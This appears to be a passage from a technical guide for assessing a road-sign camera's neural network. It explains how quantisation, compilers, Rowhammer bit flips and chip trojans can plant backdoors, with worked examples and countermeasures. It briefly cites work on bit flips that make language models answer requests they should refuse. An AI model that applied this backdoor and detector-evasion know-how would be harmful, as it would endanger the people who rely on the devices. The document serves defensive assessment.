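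StegoNet partly answers the objection. Liu, Liu and colleagues used a model format that can carry code, and put the extraction program inside the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities. On an isolated Nvidia board, the network classified pictures normally until a printed chessboard appeared in front of the camera. The extraction program then assembled the payload, which deleted files and froze the system. The attackers did not need to compromise the board beforehand or connect to it.

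But StegoNet depends on a file that can run code. If the format stores only weights and the firmware is clean, a hidden payload is just data that never runs. An assessor with limited time should deal with the file format and firmware before hidden payloads.

Converting the model also removes a payload hidden in its weights, even if the assessor hasn't found it. If an attacker has replaced the last two bytes of 0.2317, the weight is between 0.2314 and 0.2324, depending on the hidden data. That is 46.3 to 46.5 steps of 0.005, and the converter stores every value in that range as 46, so the hidden bytes are lost. A three-byte payload can't survive either, since its 24 bits don't fit into the 8 bits stored for each weight. The payloads that matter for the camera are therefore those that someone adds after quantisation.

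Retraining is a less dependable way to destroy a payload. When Liu, Liu and colleagues retrained every layer of AlexNet, about half the bits of a low-bit payload flipped, which left nothing useful. But engineers who adapt a network to a new task often retrain only its last layer, and this flipped just 8% of the bits. A payload stored in the signs of the weights lost no bits, because a weight rarely changes sign in retraining. Most signs would survive quantisation too. But sign hiding stores only one bit per weight, about 6 kB in the camera, and Wang and colleagues point out that the extraction program also needs a huge list of which weights to read.

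### Rounding that adds a backdoor

Conversion can do more harm than a hidden payload, because it can change the camera's answers without any extra program. The last layer computes the score for "stop" from 2,048 weights. Quantisation moves each weight by up to 0.0025, normally up or down at random, so the errors mostly cancel. If every input to the layer were 1, the errors would typically add up to about 0.07, but they would add up to 5.1 if every weight moved the full 0.0025 in the same direction. In the earlier example "stop" scored 9.1 and the next sign 2.3, so lowering the score for "stop" by 5.1 and raising the other by the same amount would reverse the answer.

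A dishonest model supplier can train a network so that a backdoor appears only when the customer quantises it, even if nobody has tampered with the quantisation software. The supplier trains the 32-bit network to answer correctly on pictures with or without the trigger, but to give the attacker's answer on pictures with the trigger once it is quantised, so testing the 32-bit network doesn't reveal the backdoor.

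In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), pictures containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer 9% to 29% of the time in the 32-bit networks and 96% to 100% of the time after conversion to 4 bits. The networks sorted small photographs into ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports success close to 100% at 8 bits, the camera's format, with the standard converters of TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), which proposes a way to remove such backdoors, quantisation can also bring out harmful behaviour in large language models without any trigger in the input.

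These backdoors are fragile because the supplier has to predict how each weight will round. The 2021 study of commercial frameworks recommends adding a little random noise to the 32-bit weights before conversion, so that many of them round the other way. Using a different rounding method can have the same effect. Either precaution takes little work, although the company then has to measure the network's accuracy again.

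The quantiser may also be malicious. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called QURA, which adds a backdoor to a clean network by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down. It needs only the small set of sample pictures that customers normally give a quantiser so that it can measure the range of values inside the network. On VGG-16, QURA's attack success rate was 100%, and accuracy fell by 0.8%. In a preliminary test, 8-bit networks were harder to manipulate than 4-bit ones, because their rounding steps are smaller and so rounding a weight the wrong way changes it less.

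An assessor can catch this kind of tampering with a short program that works out the step size independently, rounds each of the 50,000 weights to the nearest step, and compares the results with the file. The weight of 0.2317 should be stored as 46, as calculated earlier. If the file contains 47, the quantiser didn't round to the nearest step. Some legitimate quantisers also do this for certain weights to improve accuracy, so the company must choose plain rounding to use this check.

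### Compilers that change the answer

The compiler runs after the quantiser, and it can be malicious too. In ImpNet, the attack described earlier, the compiler adds a test for the trigger and a branch that replaces the network's output when the test succeeds. The image trigger is a patch of 10 × 10 pixels with three colour values each. For each of these 300 values, the trigger specifies whether it must equal a certain number or differ from it, so a random patch has about a 1 in 2^300 chance of matching. Clifford and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 100% and no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

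They then looked for the backdoor in the machine code of an infected language network. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000, in a program several times that size. They could find it because they knew what to look for, and they consider the search intractable in general. Automatic code checkers don't help much, because they look for programming errors and the added code has none. Running the network a second time with slight random noise on the input would disturb this trigger, but it doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.

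Even a compiler with no malicious code can activate a backdoor. Computers round after every floating-point addition, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers reorder additions to save time. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that this reordering changed the outputs of ordinary networks by about a millionth at most and never changed the predicted class.

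They then built networks in which the tiny difference decides the answer. They chose a trigger and adjusted a bias in an early layer so that, on pictures with the trigger, a sum is just below zero in the original network and just above zero in the compiled one. The ReLU turns the negative sum into 0 and leaves the positive one unchanged. They trained the later layers to give the attacker's answer whenever that small positive value reaches them.

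Across six networks, three unmodified commercial compilers and two kinds of processor, the attack succeeded 96.6% to 100% of the time after compilation. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors could not distinguish the networks from clean ones. On ordinary pictures, the original and compiled networks agreed at least 99.9% of the time. An attacker could also target one combination of compiler and processor. One such network gave the attacker's answer 99.8% of the time on its target and about 11%, roughly chance, on the other five combinations. Testing a network on a laptop may therefore not show how it will behave on the camera.

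Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 popular networks with no known tampering, and found patterns that change the compiled network's answer in 31 of them. This is less serious than it sounds, because they searched for pictures on which the top two scores were almost equal, where any small disturbance can change the answer. The patterns were also large, and an attacker couldn't choose the resulting answer as freely as with a planted backdoor. The agreement rule suggested earlier for the camera ignores near-ties, so it would not count most of these cases as failures.

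The camera is probably less exposed than the networks in this study, because it computes mainly with integers. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. Some steps between layers may still use floating-point numbers, so the assessor should ask the company which steps do. The same rounding differences can undermine mathematical proofs about a network.

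### A procedure for the camera's model file

The assessor first asks for the reference model in a weights-only format, digitally signed by the supplier, and records the file's hash. A valid signature doesn't make a file harmless, as Keenadu's signed firmware showed. Clifford and colleagues note that anyone who relies on a signature also has to trust everything the signer used, including the signer's own suppliers.

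The hash of the 200 kB reference model won't match that of the 50 kB file in the camera, because quantisation changes nearly every byte. The company therefore needs a record that links the two files, containing every setting and the hashes of the reference model, the sample pictures, the quantiser, the compiler and the finished file. The assessor can then copy the model file out of the camera's flash and check that its hash matches the one recorded for the finished file.

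Such a record can be false if the computer that produced it was compromised, so someone else should repeat the conversion on a separate computer, with tools from a separate source, and obtain exactly the same bytes. Engineers call this a reproducible build. It exposes tampering on either computer, but two copies of the same malicious compiler will produce the same malicious file. Even without tampering, some compilers give a different result each time, because they try several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest. The company has to make these choices the same in both conversions for the files to match reliably.

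For a network as small as the camera's, a programmer can skip the specialised compiler and write the layers as a few hundred lines of ordinary code that another person can read. The camera may run more slowly, and the company still has to trust an ordinary compiler. A network with millions of weights would usually be too slow this way.

The last step is to run the reference model and the finished camera on the same pictures and compare their answers. *ProCerDCL* (2026) treats this as estimating how often the two disagree, and warns that showing a low rate takes many samples, each of which needs a run of both networks. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 random pictures would show no disagreement only about 5% of the time, so finding none is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. To show a rate below 1 in a million, the assessor needs about 3 million pictures, which takes about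 28 hours at 30 pictures a second.

This comparison is good at finding accidental errors, such as a wrong step size or a layer the compiler mistranslated. It is poor at finding backdoors, because the estimate applies only to pictures like those in the test, and the test pictures won't include the attacker's trigger.

| Attack | Dishonest party | Inspecting the 32-bit model | Repeating the conversion with clean tools | Comparing answers on ordinary pictures |
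|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor activated by honest quantisation | Model supplier | Usually misses it | Misses it; clean tools activate it too | Misses it |
| Backdoor added by a malicious quantiser | Toolchain supplier | Misses it | Catches it | Usually misses it |
| Backdoor added by a malicious compiler | Toolchain supplier | Misses it | Catches it, if the build is reproducible | Misses it |
| Backdoor activated by an honest compiler | Model supplier | Four detectors missed it | Misses it; clean tools activate it too | Misses it |

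None of these three checks catches a backdoor that a dishonest model supplier has designed with the conversion in mind. The assessor has to look for such backdoors in the converted network, running on the camera's own chip. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that nearly all evaluations of backdoor defences use full-precision networks, while phones and small devices routinely run quantised ones. A supplier's report that a 32-bit model passed a backdoor scan is therefore weak evidence about the 8-bit network in the camera.

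## Checking memory while the model is running

The camera computes with a copy of the weights in working memory, so a correct model file in flash doesn't guarantee correct answers. The camera may use the same copy for months, and measured boot doesn't detect any change to it after start-up.

Malware that exists only in working memory can overwrite the copy of the weights there, and heat or a cosmic ray can flip a bit. An attacker can also use a method called Rowhammer to change weights in memory that they have no permission to write to.

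### How reading one row of memory changes another

DRAM holds each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards. To read anything from a row, the memory opens the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. The next refresh normally restores the charge. But if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never writes to the row that changes, so the usual limits on where each program may write don't prevent this.

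The number of row openings needed to flip a bit has fallen over the years. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements of 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for the newer DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones and small devices.

Memory makers responded with a defence called Target Row Refresh, which watches for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open many others as decoys.

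Weak cells are in different places on every chip, but on any one chip their locations tend to stay the same, and each cell tends to flip in the same direction every time. An attacker can therefore look for a useful weak cell in their own memory, then try to get the system to put somebody else's data there.

### What one flip does to a weight

The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on the number format. The eight exponent bits of a 32-bit floating-point number hold the exponent plus 127. The weight 0.5 is 2^−1, so its exponent bits hold 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top bit flips, they hold 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

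Suppose this weight is in the camera's last layer and links one feature to the "speed limit" score. The camera will report a speed limit for every picture in which that feature is present at all. Pictures in which the ReLU has set the feature to zero are unaffected, because zero times a huge number is zero.

Most other flips in the same weight are harmless. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006, and flipping the lowest exponent bit only doubles it.

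In the camera's finished file, the weights are 8-bit integers. The number 5 is stored as 00000101, and the top bit counts as −128, so flipping that bit turns 5 into −123. With a step of 0.005, the weight goes from 0.025 to −0.615. In the earlier example, "stop" scored 9.1 and the next sign 2.3, and a change of 0.64 in one weight could close that gap only if the feature's value were above 10. A single flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, so the camera would probably still recognise the sign after a random flip.

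The 8-bit file does have a few fragile places. Converters commonly keep the biases as 32-bit integers, and flipping the top bit of one shifts a result by about two billion steps. But the camera's 70 biases take up only 280 bytes, about half a percent of the model.

### From wrong answers to control of the computer

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues tested it on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card that has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory and that cloud companies also rent out. They flipped eight bits across four banks, which are separate blocks of the memory.

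The attacked networks used 16-bit floating-point weights, a format in which flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. A single flip cut the accuracy of five well-known image networks by 56% to 80%. On the project's website, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) describe accuracy falling from 80% to 0.1%. The attack needs no special rights, but the attacker must run a program on the card that holds the victim's network, and the card's error correction must be off.

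In 2026, three teams went further with GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, attacks that target the card's page tables. These tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. If a bit flip changes an entry, one of the attacker's addresses may lead to another page table, which the attacker's program can then edit. This lets the program read and write all of the card's memory, including the weights of every network, and it can try to reach the host computer's main memory.

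An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware meant to prevent that last step by limiting which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host with the IOMMU disabled, and that Ubuntu systems commonly leave it disabled by default.

GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. According to The Hacker News (2026), it exploits memory-safety bugs in Nvidia's driver, the host program that controls the card. An assessor should still confirm that the IOMMU is on, but can't conclude from this alone that the host is safe.

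Nvidia's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). The GPUThor paper reports that ECC stopped all the attacks known in the spring of 2026, which produced so few bit flips that two hardly ever fell close together. This contradicts Sims, who wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow the new attacks.

### Why three flips can defeat error correction

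ECC memory stores extra check bits with the data. A small version protects 11 data bits with five check bits. Fifteen of these 16 bits are numbered 1 to 15. A circuit uses them to calculate a number that is 0 if none of them has flipped and equals the flipped bit's position if one has. If bit 5 flips, the result is 5, and the circuit flips bit 5 back. The sixteenth bit, called the parity bit, lets the circuit tell whether the number of flips is odd or even.

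If several bits flip, their positions combine in binary, with any two ones in the same column cancelling out. Positions 3 (0011) and 5 (0101) give 6 (0110), and combining that with position 9 (1001) gives 15 (1111).

| Bits that flip | Combined position | Number of flips | What the circuit does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back | Correct data |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | Even | Reports an error it can't correct | Data lost, with a warning |
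| 3, 5 and 9 | 15 | Odd | Flips bit 15 | Four wrong bits |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 0 | Odd | Flips the parity bit | Three wrong data bits pass |

Flips at positions 3, 5 and 9 leave the same pattern as a single flip at 15, so these check bits can't distinguish the two cases. Codes of this kind correct one flip and detect two, but give no guarantee for three. That is usually enough for accidental flips, which are rare and scattered. An attacker who can cause enough flips will eventually get several in the same group.

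Nvidia doesn't publish its design, but Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that the A6000 protects each 16 bytes of data with one check byte. In the camera's format, 16 bytes would hold 16 weights.

### GPUThor and the dispute about ECC

The GPUThor attack, published in August 2026, opens the rows next to its target much more often than the decoy rows. This works because Target Row Refresh acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals on the tested cards. The attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer.

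The paper's results for each card, from four banks, are as follows.

| Card | Flips, ECC off | 16-byte groups with two flips, ECC off | 16-byte groups with three flips, ECC off | Errors with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 | Not tested |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 | Not tested |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 | Not tested |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 | 94 detected, 1 silent |

Press accounts disagree about what GPUThor achieved with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says it gained full control of the host on all four cards. In *GPUThor*, an article for Kaspersky, Root (2026) writes that the researchers couldn't demonstrate arbitrary code execution.

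The paper supports neither account. The researchers rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on, so they tested ECC only on their own A6000. On that card, they gained administrator rights on the host in two ways.

One attack used the silent error, in which three bits flipped and the card wrongly changed a fourth while trying to correct the error. The program kept running with the corrupted page table, and the researchers used the GPUBreach method to take over the host with the IOMMU on. The other attack used errors that the card had detected. An A6000 shuts its programs down after such an error, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, and the attack gained administrator rights in less than one. This attack worked only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places the attack could use. Finding a usable set of flips took about four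 days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

According to OSG's (2026) summary for the operators of a shared pool of research computers, Nvidia's August notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, and says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is consistent with the attack through detected errors, but the paper shows that the silent error got past both protections. Since the GPUBreach method relies on driver bugs, an updated driver might also close that route. The flips would still happen, and OSG warns that a driver update alone isn't a full remedy.

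GPUThor can also disable a card without altering any network. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one detected error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. Within 18 hours the card had marked itself as defective.

Attacks on some types of memory have failed so far. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on 1 GB of memory in each of several other cards. They found no bit flips on the A30 (which uses stacked HBM2 memory), cards with GDDR6X, or newer cards with GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers also failed in the spring to compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

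The A10 also showed no flips, although it belongs to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards and uses GDDR6. The cards that showed no flips may have a better defence, or they may just need a different pattern of reads. An assessor can therefore record that nobody has shown them to be vulnerable, but not that they are safe.

### Flips that install a backdoor

An attacker who only wants to ruin a network with a million floating-point weights may be able to do so by flipping the top exponent bit of almost any one of them. The attacker doesn't need to know what the weights are for, but the owner will soon notice that the network has stopped working.

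A backdoor has to leave the network's ordinary answers unchanged, so the attacker must flip particular bits. The GPUThor paper cites OneFlip, a 2025 attack by Li, Meng and colleagues, and the title of the OneFlip paper states that one flip is enough. The GPUThor paper also cites *PrisonBreak*, by Coalson, Woo and colleagues, on using at most 25 flips to get language models to answer requests they should refuse.

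One flipped bit could be enough to change the camera's answer. Suppose the camera used the 32-bit network, and a weight of 0.2317 in its last layer linked some feature to "speed limit". The weight's exponent is stored as 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the second-lowest bit of the exponent changes it to 126, which multiplies the weight by four, to 0.9268. If the feature normally has a value between 0 and 1, the score for "speed limit" rises by at most 0.7, so few answers change.

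The attacker then designs a sticker that raises the feature to 15. Without the flip, the sticker adds 15 × 0.2317 = 3.5 to the "speed limit" score of 2.3, and the total of 5.8 is still below the 9.1 for "stop". With the flip, it adds 13.9, and "speed limit" wins with 16.2.

Attacking the 8-bit network this way is harder but still possible. A weight of −1 step is stored as 11111111, and flipping the top bit gives 127 steps, so the weight goes from −0.005 to 0.635. But quantised networks usually limit each feature to the range the quantiser measured on sample pictures. If that limit is 4, the altered weight can add only about 2.5 to the score. The attacker needs to add 6.8, which would take three such flips.

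To do this, the attacker has to know the weights, find weak memory cells that flip the right bits in the right direction, get the network loaded into that part of memory, and later show the camera the sticker. This is much harder than wrecking the network, although anyone who can download the same model, or buy the same camera and read its flash memory, can get the weights. Inspecting the model file won't reveal the backdoor, because the file hasn't changed.

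### Devices that run no outside code

The GPU attacks require the attacker to run a program of their choice on the same card, but the road-sign camera runs only its maker's software. An attacker who can only show signs to the camera can't use Rowhammer, because the camera reads its weights in nearly the same order whatever is in the picture.

However, the memory itself may well be vulnerable. Researchers have flipped bits in DDR3, DDR4, DDR5 and LPDDR, the types an embedded device is likely to have. Lin and colleagues mention an attack on the LPDDR memory of an ARM processor. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson, Nvidia's range for embedded devices, among the products for which the company recommended ECC in 2025.

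The assessor therefore has to find out whether the device runs any outside code. This includes another company's application or a script in a web page, since researchers have carried out Rowhammer attacks from inside browsers. They have also carried them out over a type of fast network connection that gives one computer direct access to another's memory, but a roadside camera is unlikely to have one.

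An intruder who breaks in through the network might start with limited rights and use Rowhammer to gain more. One who already has full rights doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can write new weights directly into memory. Rowhammer is therefore a smaller worry than ordinary malware for a device that runs no outside code and has no browser or I/O links of this kind.

The camera's maker could protect the weights from Rowhammer by keeping all 50 kB in SRAM on the chip, because Rowhammer affects DRAM. Many microcontrollers have no DRAM. Bits in SRAM can still flip by accident, so some checking is worthwhile there too.

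### Checks on the running device

ECC is the only one of these checks that works every time the device reads its memory. The assessor should first find out whether the device has ECC and whether it is on, since many cheap devices don't have it and some cloud companies leave it off. On an A6000 it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow a network by up to 10%.

Someone also has to read the error log. A few corrected errors in a year may be accidents, but a sudden run of them suggests an attack. Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors and then mostly stops rising, so the operator should record the count often and investigate early. The card counts a miscorrected triple error as a corrected error, so the log does contain an entry, contrary to The Next Web's claim that such an error leaves no trace. However, nothing in the entry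 shows that the data is now wrong.

The device can also hash the weights in memory at intervals and compare the result with the hash computed when they were loaded. A processor that hashes 10 MB a second takes 5 milliseconds to hash the camera's 50 kB of weights. Summing the weights would be faster, but two bit flips can cancel out. For example, if one weight changes from 5 to −123 and another from −123 to 5, the sum stays the same.

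The hash has to cover the biases and step sizes as well as the weights, and the program has to read all of them from the DRAM itself. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and hashing a clean copy in the cache wouldn't reveal a flipped bit in the DRAM that the accelerator reads. If malware controls the operating system, it can report the expected hash whatever the memory contains, which is why DeepAttest did its checks inside a trusted execution environment.

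Known-answer inputs test more of the system than a hash of the DRAM does, because they can also catch errors in the accelerator and its buffers. The camera stores a few pictures with the scores that the approved network gives them. From time to time, it runs its network on these pictures and compares the new scores with the stored ones. It should compare the exact scores. In the 32-bit backdoor example, the flip changed one score by at most 0.7 on ordinary pictures, so the camera would usually report the same sign even though the score had changed. Integer arithmetic should give identical scores every time, but a floating-point network may need a small tolerance.

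A few pictures won't test every weight, because a weight in the last layer has no effect when the feature it multiplies is zero. If each feature were zero in half the pictures, independently of the others, ten pictures would leave about 1 in 1,024 of the last layer's weights untested, or about 44 of them. Real features tend to occur together, so the test would need more pictures than that. At 30 pictures a second, a hundred would take about three seconds, but the camera can't be used to monitor the road during the test.

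Reloading the weights from flash removes any change to the copy in memory, including one that no check has found. The device should verify the file before copying it. It should also hash the old copy before overwriting it, so that evidence of an attack isn't lost. Reloading doesn't repair a weak memory cell, so an attacker who still has access can flip the same bit again if the weights return to the same physical location.

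The best protection for a shared graphics card is to keep strangers' programs off it. This costs more because the owner can no longer rent out the spare time, but it removes the access that all the published GPU attacks require. Running code downloaded from the internet gives strangers' programs that access even on an unshared card.

### An attack between two checks

Suppose the camera hashes its weights once a minute. Malware with full rights swaps the weights for "stop" with those for "speed limit" five seconds after one check and restores them ten seconds before the next. In those 45 seconds the camera processes 1,350 pictures with the wrong weights, and both hashes match.

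A Rowhammer flip is harder to hide in this way. A weak cell usually flips in only one direction, so the attacker needs another way to restore the bit. The next hash should therefore find the flip, unless the attacker first makes the camera restart and load clean weights. But the camera may already have misread the sign the attacker was targeting by the time the hash runs.

Checking more often, at times the attacker can't predict, reduces the risk. If the attacker needs the altered weights for five seconds, random checks will miss the change about 92% of the time if they average one a minute, and about 0.7% of the time if they average one a second. At one check a second, hashing takes up about 0.5% of the processor's time. These figures assume that the attacker can't tell when a check is starting. Malware on the same processor may be able to tell and restore the weights before they are hashed,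 so the check should run on separate hardware or in a protected area that the malware can't observe.

Hashing the weights also does not detect attacks on other data in memory. When GPUThor used a detected error to take over the host, it changed page tables and took less than a millisecond. Hashing the weights every second would have given the same result before and after the takeover.

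## Checking the chip that does the arithmetic

The accelerator can change the weights after fetching them, so the camera can misread signs even when every check on its memory passes. Hashing the DRAM won't reveal the change, because the copy there is still correct. The assessor therefore also needs evidence that the chip does the arithmetic its buyers expect.

### How a trojan gets into a chip

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger circuit, which waits for a rare condition, and a second circuit that does the damage when the condition occurs. A counter can serve as the trigger. At 30 pictures a second, a 32-bit counter in the camera's accelerator that went up by one with every picture would take about four and a half years to reach its highest value. No factory test lasts that long, and the counter would take up very little of the chip. Lee and colleagues note that a trojan can produce wrong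 results, leak information or drain a device's battery.

Engineers describe a chip's circuit in a language that looks like computer code, and they often license whole blocks of the design from other companies, sometimes including the accelerator. Software translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software arranges the gates on the chip, and a factory, often owned by yet another company, manufactures it. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) names four parties who could tamper with the chip, often without help from the others: the designer, the supplier of a licensed block, someone who intercepts the design files on their way between companies, and the manufacturer.

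Encrypting a licensed block doesn't reliably protect it. Xilinx, now part of AMD, uses an industry standard to encrypt the accelerator block that Warnecke and colleagues studied. But published flaws in that standard let an attacker decrypt such a block, change it and encrypt it again.

An attacker can also tamper with a chip through the software used to design it. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes an attack on FINN, a set of tools that turns a quantised network into a circuit for an FPGA. The attack adds a trojan to the last layer while the tools are generating the circuit's code, without changing the network's weights. A counter activates the trojan, which then swaps, raises or lowers scores. No step in the design process detected the trojan, and it reduced accuracy as intended on a small FPGA board. The study leaves tests of dedicated checking tools for future work, so those tools might still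 detect it.

### The first attack on a neural network

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) described what they believed was the first attack of this kind. They assumed that the chip has one particular network built into it and that the attacker knows all the weights.

The attacker chooses a picture, runs the network on it and records the values inside one layer. The attacker then calculates which few neurons (units that each compute one weighted sum) must have their outputs changed to get a wrong answer. The trigger circuit detects the values the picture produces, and the second circuit changes those neurons' outputs.

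On a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack had to change an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer, or about two, to cause a wrong answer. Forcing a particular wrong answer took 0.39%, or about 23. (The paper's abstract gives 0.03% for a particular wrong answer, but its results don't support that.) The network's answers on all the other test pictures stayed the same.

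Clements and Lao simulated the attack in software and didn't build a chip. Their trojan responds only to one picture, or one very close to it, so it would be little use against a roadside camera that never records exactly the same picture twice. Most accelerators can run any network, so their designers don't know which weights they will process.

Later work required the attacker to know less about the network. In Odetola, Khalid and colleagues' *FeSHI* (2021), the attacker supplies the circuit for only some of a network's layers and never sees the first or last one. The trojan activates when values in those layers fall far outside their usual range, then corrupts the layers' output. It used up to 2% more of the FPGA's basic logic units.

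### Thirty weights replaced inside the accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues designed a trojan that an attacker can program after the chip has been sold. When the chip leaves the factory, the trojan is inactive and contains an empty store for weights and a circuit that compares memory addresses.

The attacker later gets access to a device, extracts its network and works out a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. They load the replacement weights into the trojan, along with the addresses of the originals. When the accelerator fetches weights from those addresses, the trojan substitutes the replacements. The model file and the copy in DRAM are unchanged, so their hashes still match those of the approved versions.

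The team added the trojan to the Xilinx accelerator block and ran it on an FPGA board. The network was VGG-16, trained on German traffic signs, and the backdoor made it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. The trigger was a square patch covering 6.25% of the picture, which would be 8 × 8 pixels on the road-sign camera. The team needed only 30 photographs of stop signs, which they took in their own city, to calculate the backdoor without the training data.

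Quantisation made the attack harder. One method needed to change only two weights in the 32-bit network, but those changes were so large that nearly every weight in the last layer had a different value after conversion to 8 bits. The largest weight sets the step, so if an attacker raised one of the camera's weights to 1.27, twice the present maximum, the step would double to 0.01 and the converter would store 0.2317 as 23 instead of 46. The trojan would then have to replace almost the whole layer.

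Warnecke and colleagues therefore used a method that makes smaller changes to more weights. With seven changes, the backdoor worked 90% of the time before quantisation but less often afterwards. With 30 changes, it worked 78.15% of the time on the chip, and further changes raised this only to about 83%. The backdoored network's accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94%. Quantisation alone lowered the clean network's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, so the owner wouldn't notice the further loss from the backdoor.

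The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and no slower. According to the study, the backdoor changes 0.069% of the weights, but that percentage appears to be of the roughly 44,000 weights in the last layer, not the more than 14 million in the whole network.

In the demonstration, the team loaded the replacement weights by changing the file that defines the FPGA's circuit. A trojan in an ordinary chip would need its own hidden way to receive the weights, which would take up more space.

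This trojan is also easier to find than its matching hashes suggest. Once the attacker loads it, the accelerator uses the 30 altered weights for every picture, so scores change slightly on ordinary signs too. Warnecke and colleagues say that comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same quantised network in software would reveal discrepancies, but not the trigger. The known-answer test described for the camera's memory compares exact scores, so it might need only a few dozen pictures. But the stored scores must come from software or another chip, and the camera has to repeat the test while in use, because the chip computes correctly until the attacker loads the trojan.

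The same study suggests sending the weights to the accelerator in a shuffled order as a precaution. If the camera shuffled the features and their weights together each time it started, its integer sums would stay the same, but the trojan would replace the wrong weights. This would disrupt the backdoor but wouldn't detect the trojan.

### A backdoor split between the network and the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the network and the chip. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a picture contains the trigger. One circuit in the chip detects these values, and another then changes the final scores. On a chip without these circuits, the network classifies pictures correctly even when they contain the trigger.

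HAMLOCK's circuits can read and change the exponent bits of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Suppose a neuron in the camera's 32-bit network normally has a value below 4, so its stored exponent is at most 128. The attacker adjusts the neuron so that a yellow square raises its value to 40, which has a stored exponent of 132. The trigger circuit only has to check whether the exponent is 130 or more. If it is, the second circuit adds 3 to the exponent of the "speed limit" score, which multiplies the score by eight. The "speed limit" score rises from 2.3 to 18.4 and exceeds the 9.1 for "stop".

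The researchers tested the attack with 3 × 3 pixel triggers on four sets of pictures, using the networks LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that received the attacker's answer and the largest loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Pictures | Altered chip, one neuron | Altered chip, three neurons | Altered network on an honest chip | Largest loss of accuracy |
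|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.4 points |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 96.8% to 97.0% | 0% to 0.2% | 1.0 points |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 93.6% to 96.0% | 0.5% to 0.6% | 1.8 points |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 100% | 93.0% to 97.0% | 0.1% | 2.8 points |

The loss of accuracy comes entirely from the altered weights, because on ordinary pictures the network is exactly as accurate on the altered chip as on an unaltered one. Scanners that look for backdoors in the weights found nothing, because they search for a trigger that causes a wrong answer, and no trigger does so unless the network runs on the altered chip.

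The added circuits increased each accelerator's area by at most 0.10%. They increased power use by up to 3.39% for the VGG-16 accelerator, a very compact design, and by at most 0.05% for the other two. These figures are estimates from design software, not measurements of a manufactured chip.

The trigger circuit can also include a counter or require two patterns at once. An attacker could then keep the backdoor inactive for months, or until two different stickers appear together in the camera's view.

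Some of the earlier checks would still help. In one version of the attack, an honest customer trains the network and the chip's manufacturer secretly alters the network before installing it. Repeating the conversion independently, as suggested for the camera, would expose the altered weights if the assessor can read the installed file. This check wouldn't help if the customer had downloaded and approved a network that already contained the changes.

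The altered neurons also have to run on the part of the chip that contains the trojan. This happens automatically if the chip is built for one network. On a general-purpose accelerator, Amgain and colleagues rely on the attacker controlling the compiler, which decides where each neuron runs. A company that compiled the network with independent tools might therefore break the attack without knowing about it.

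### How likely such an attack is

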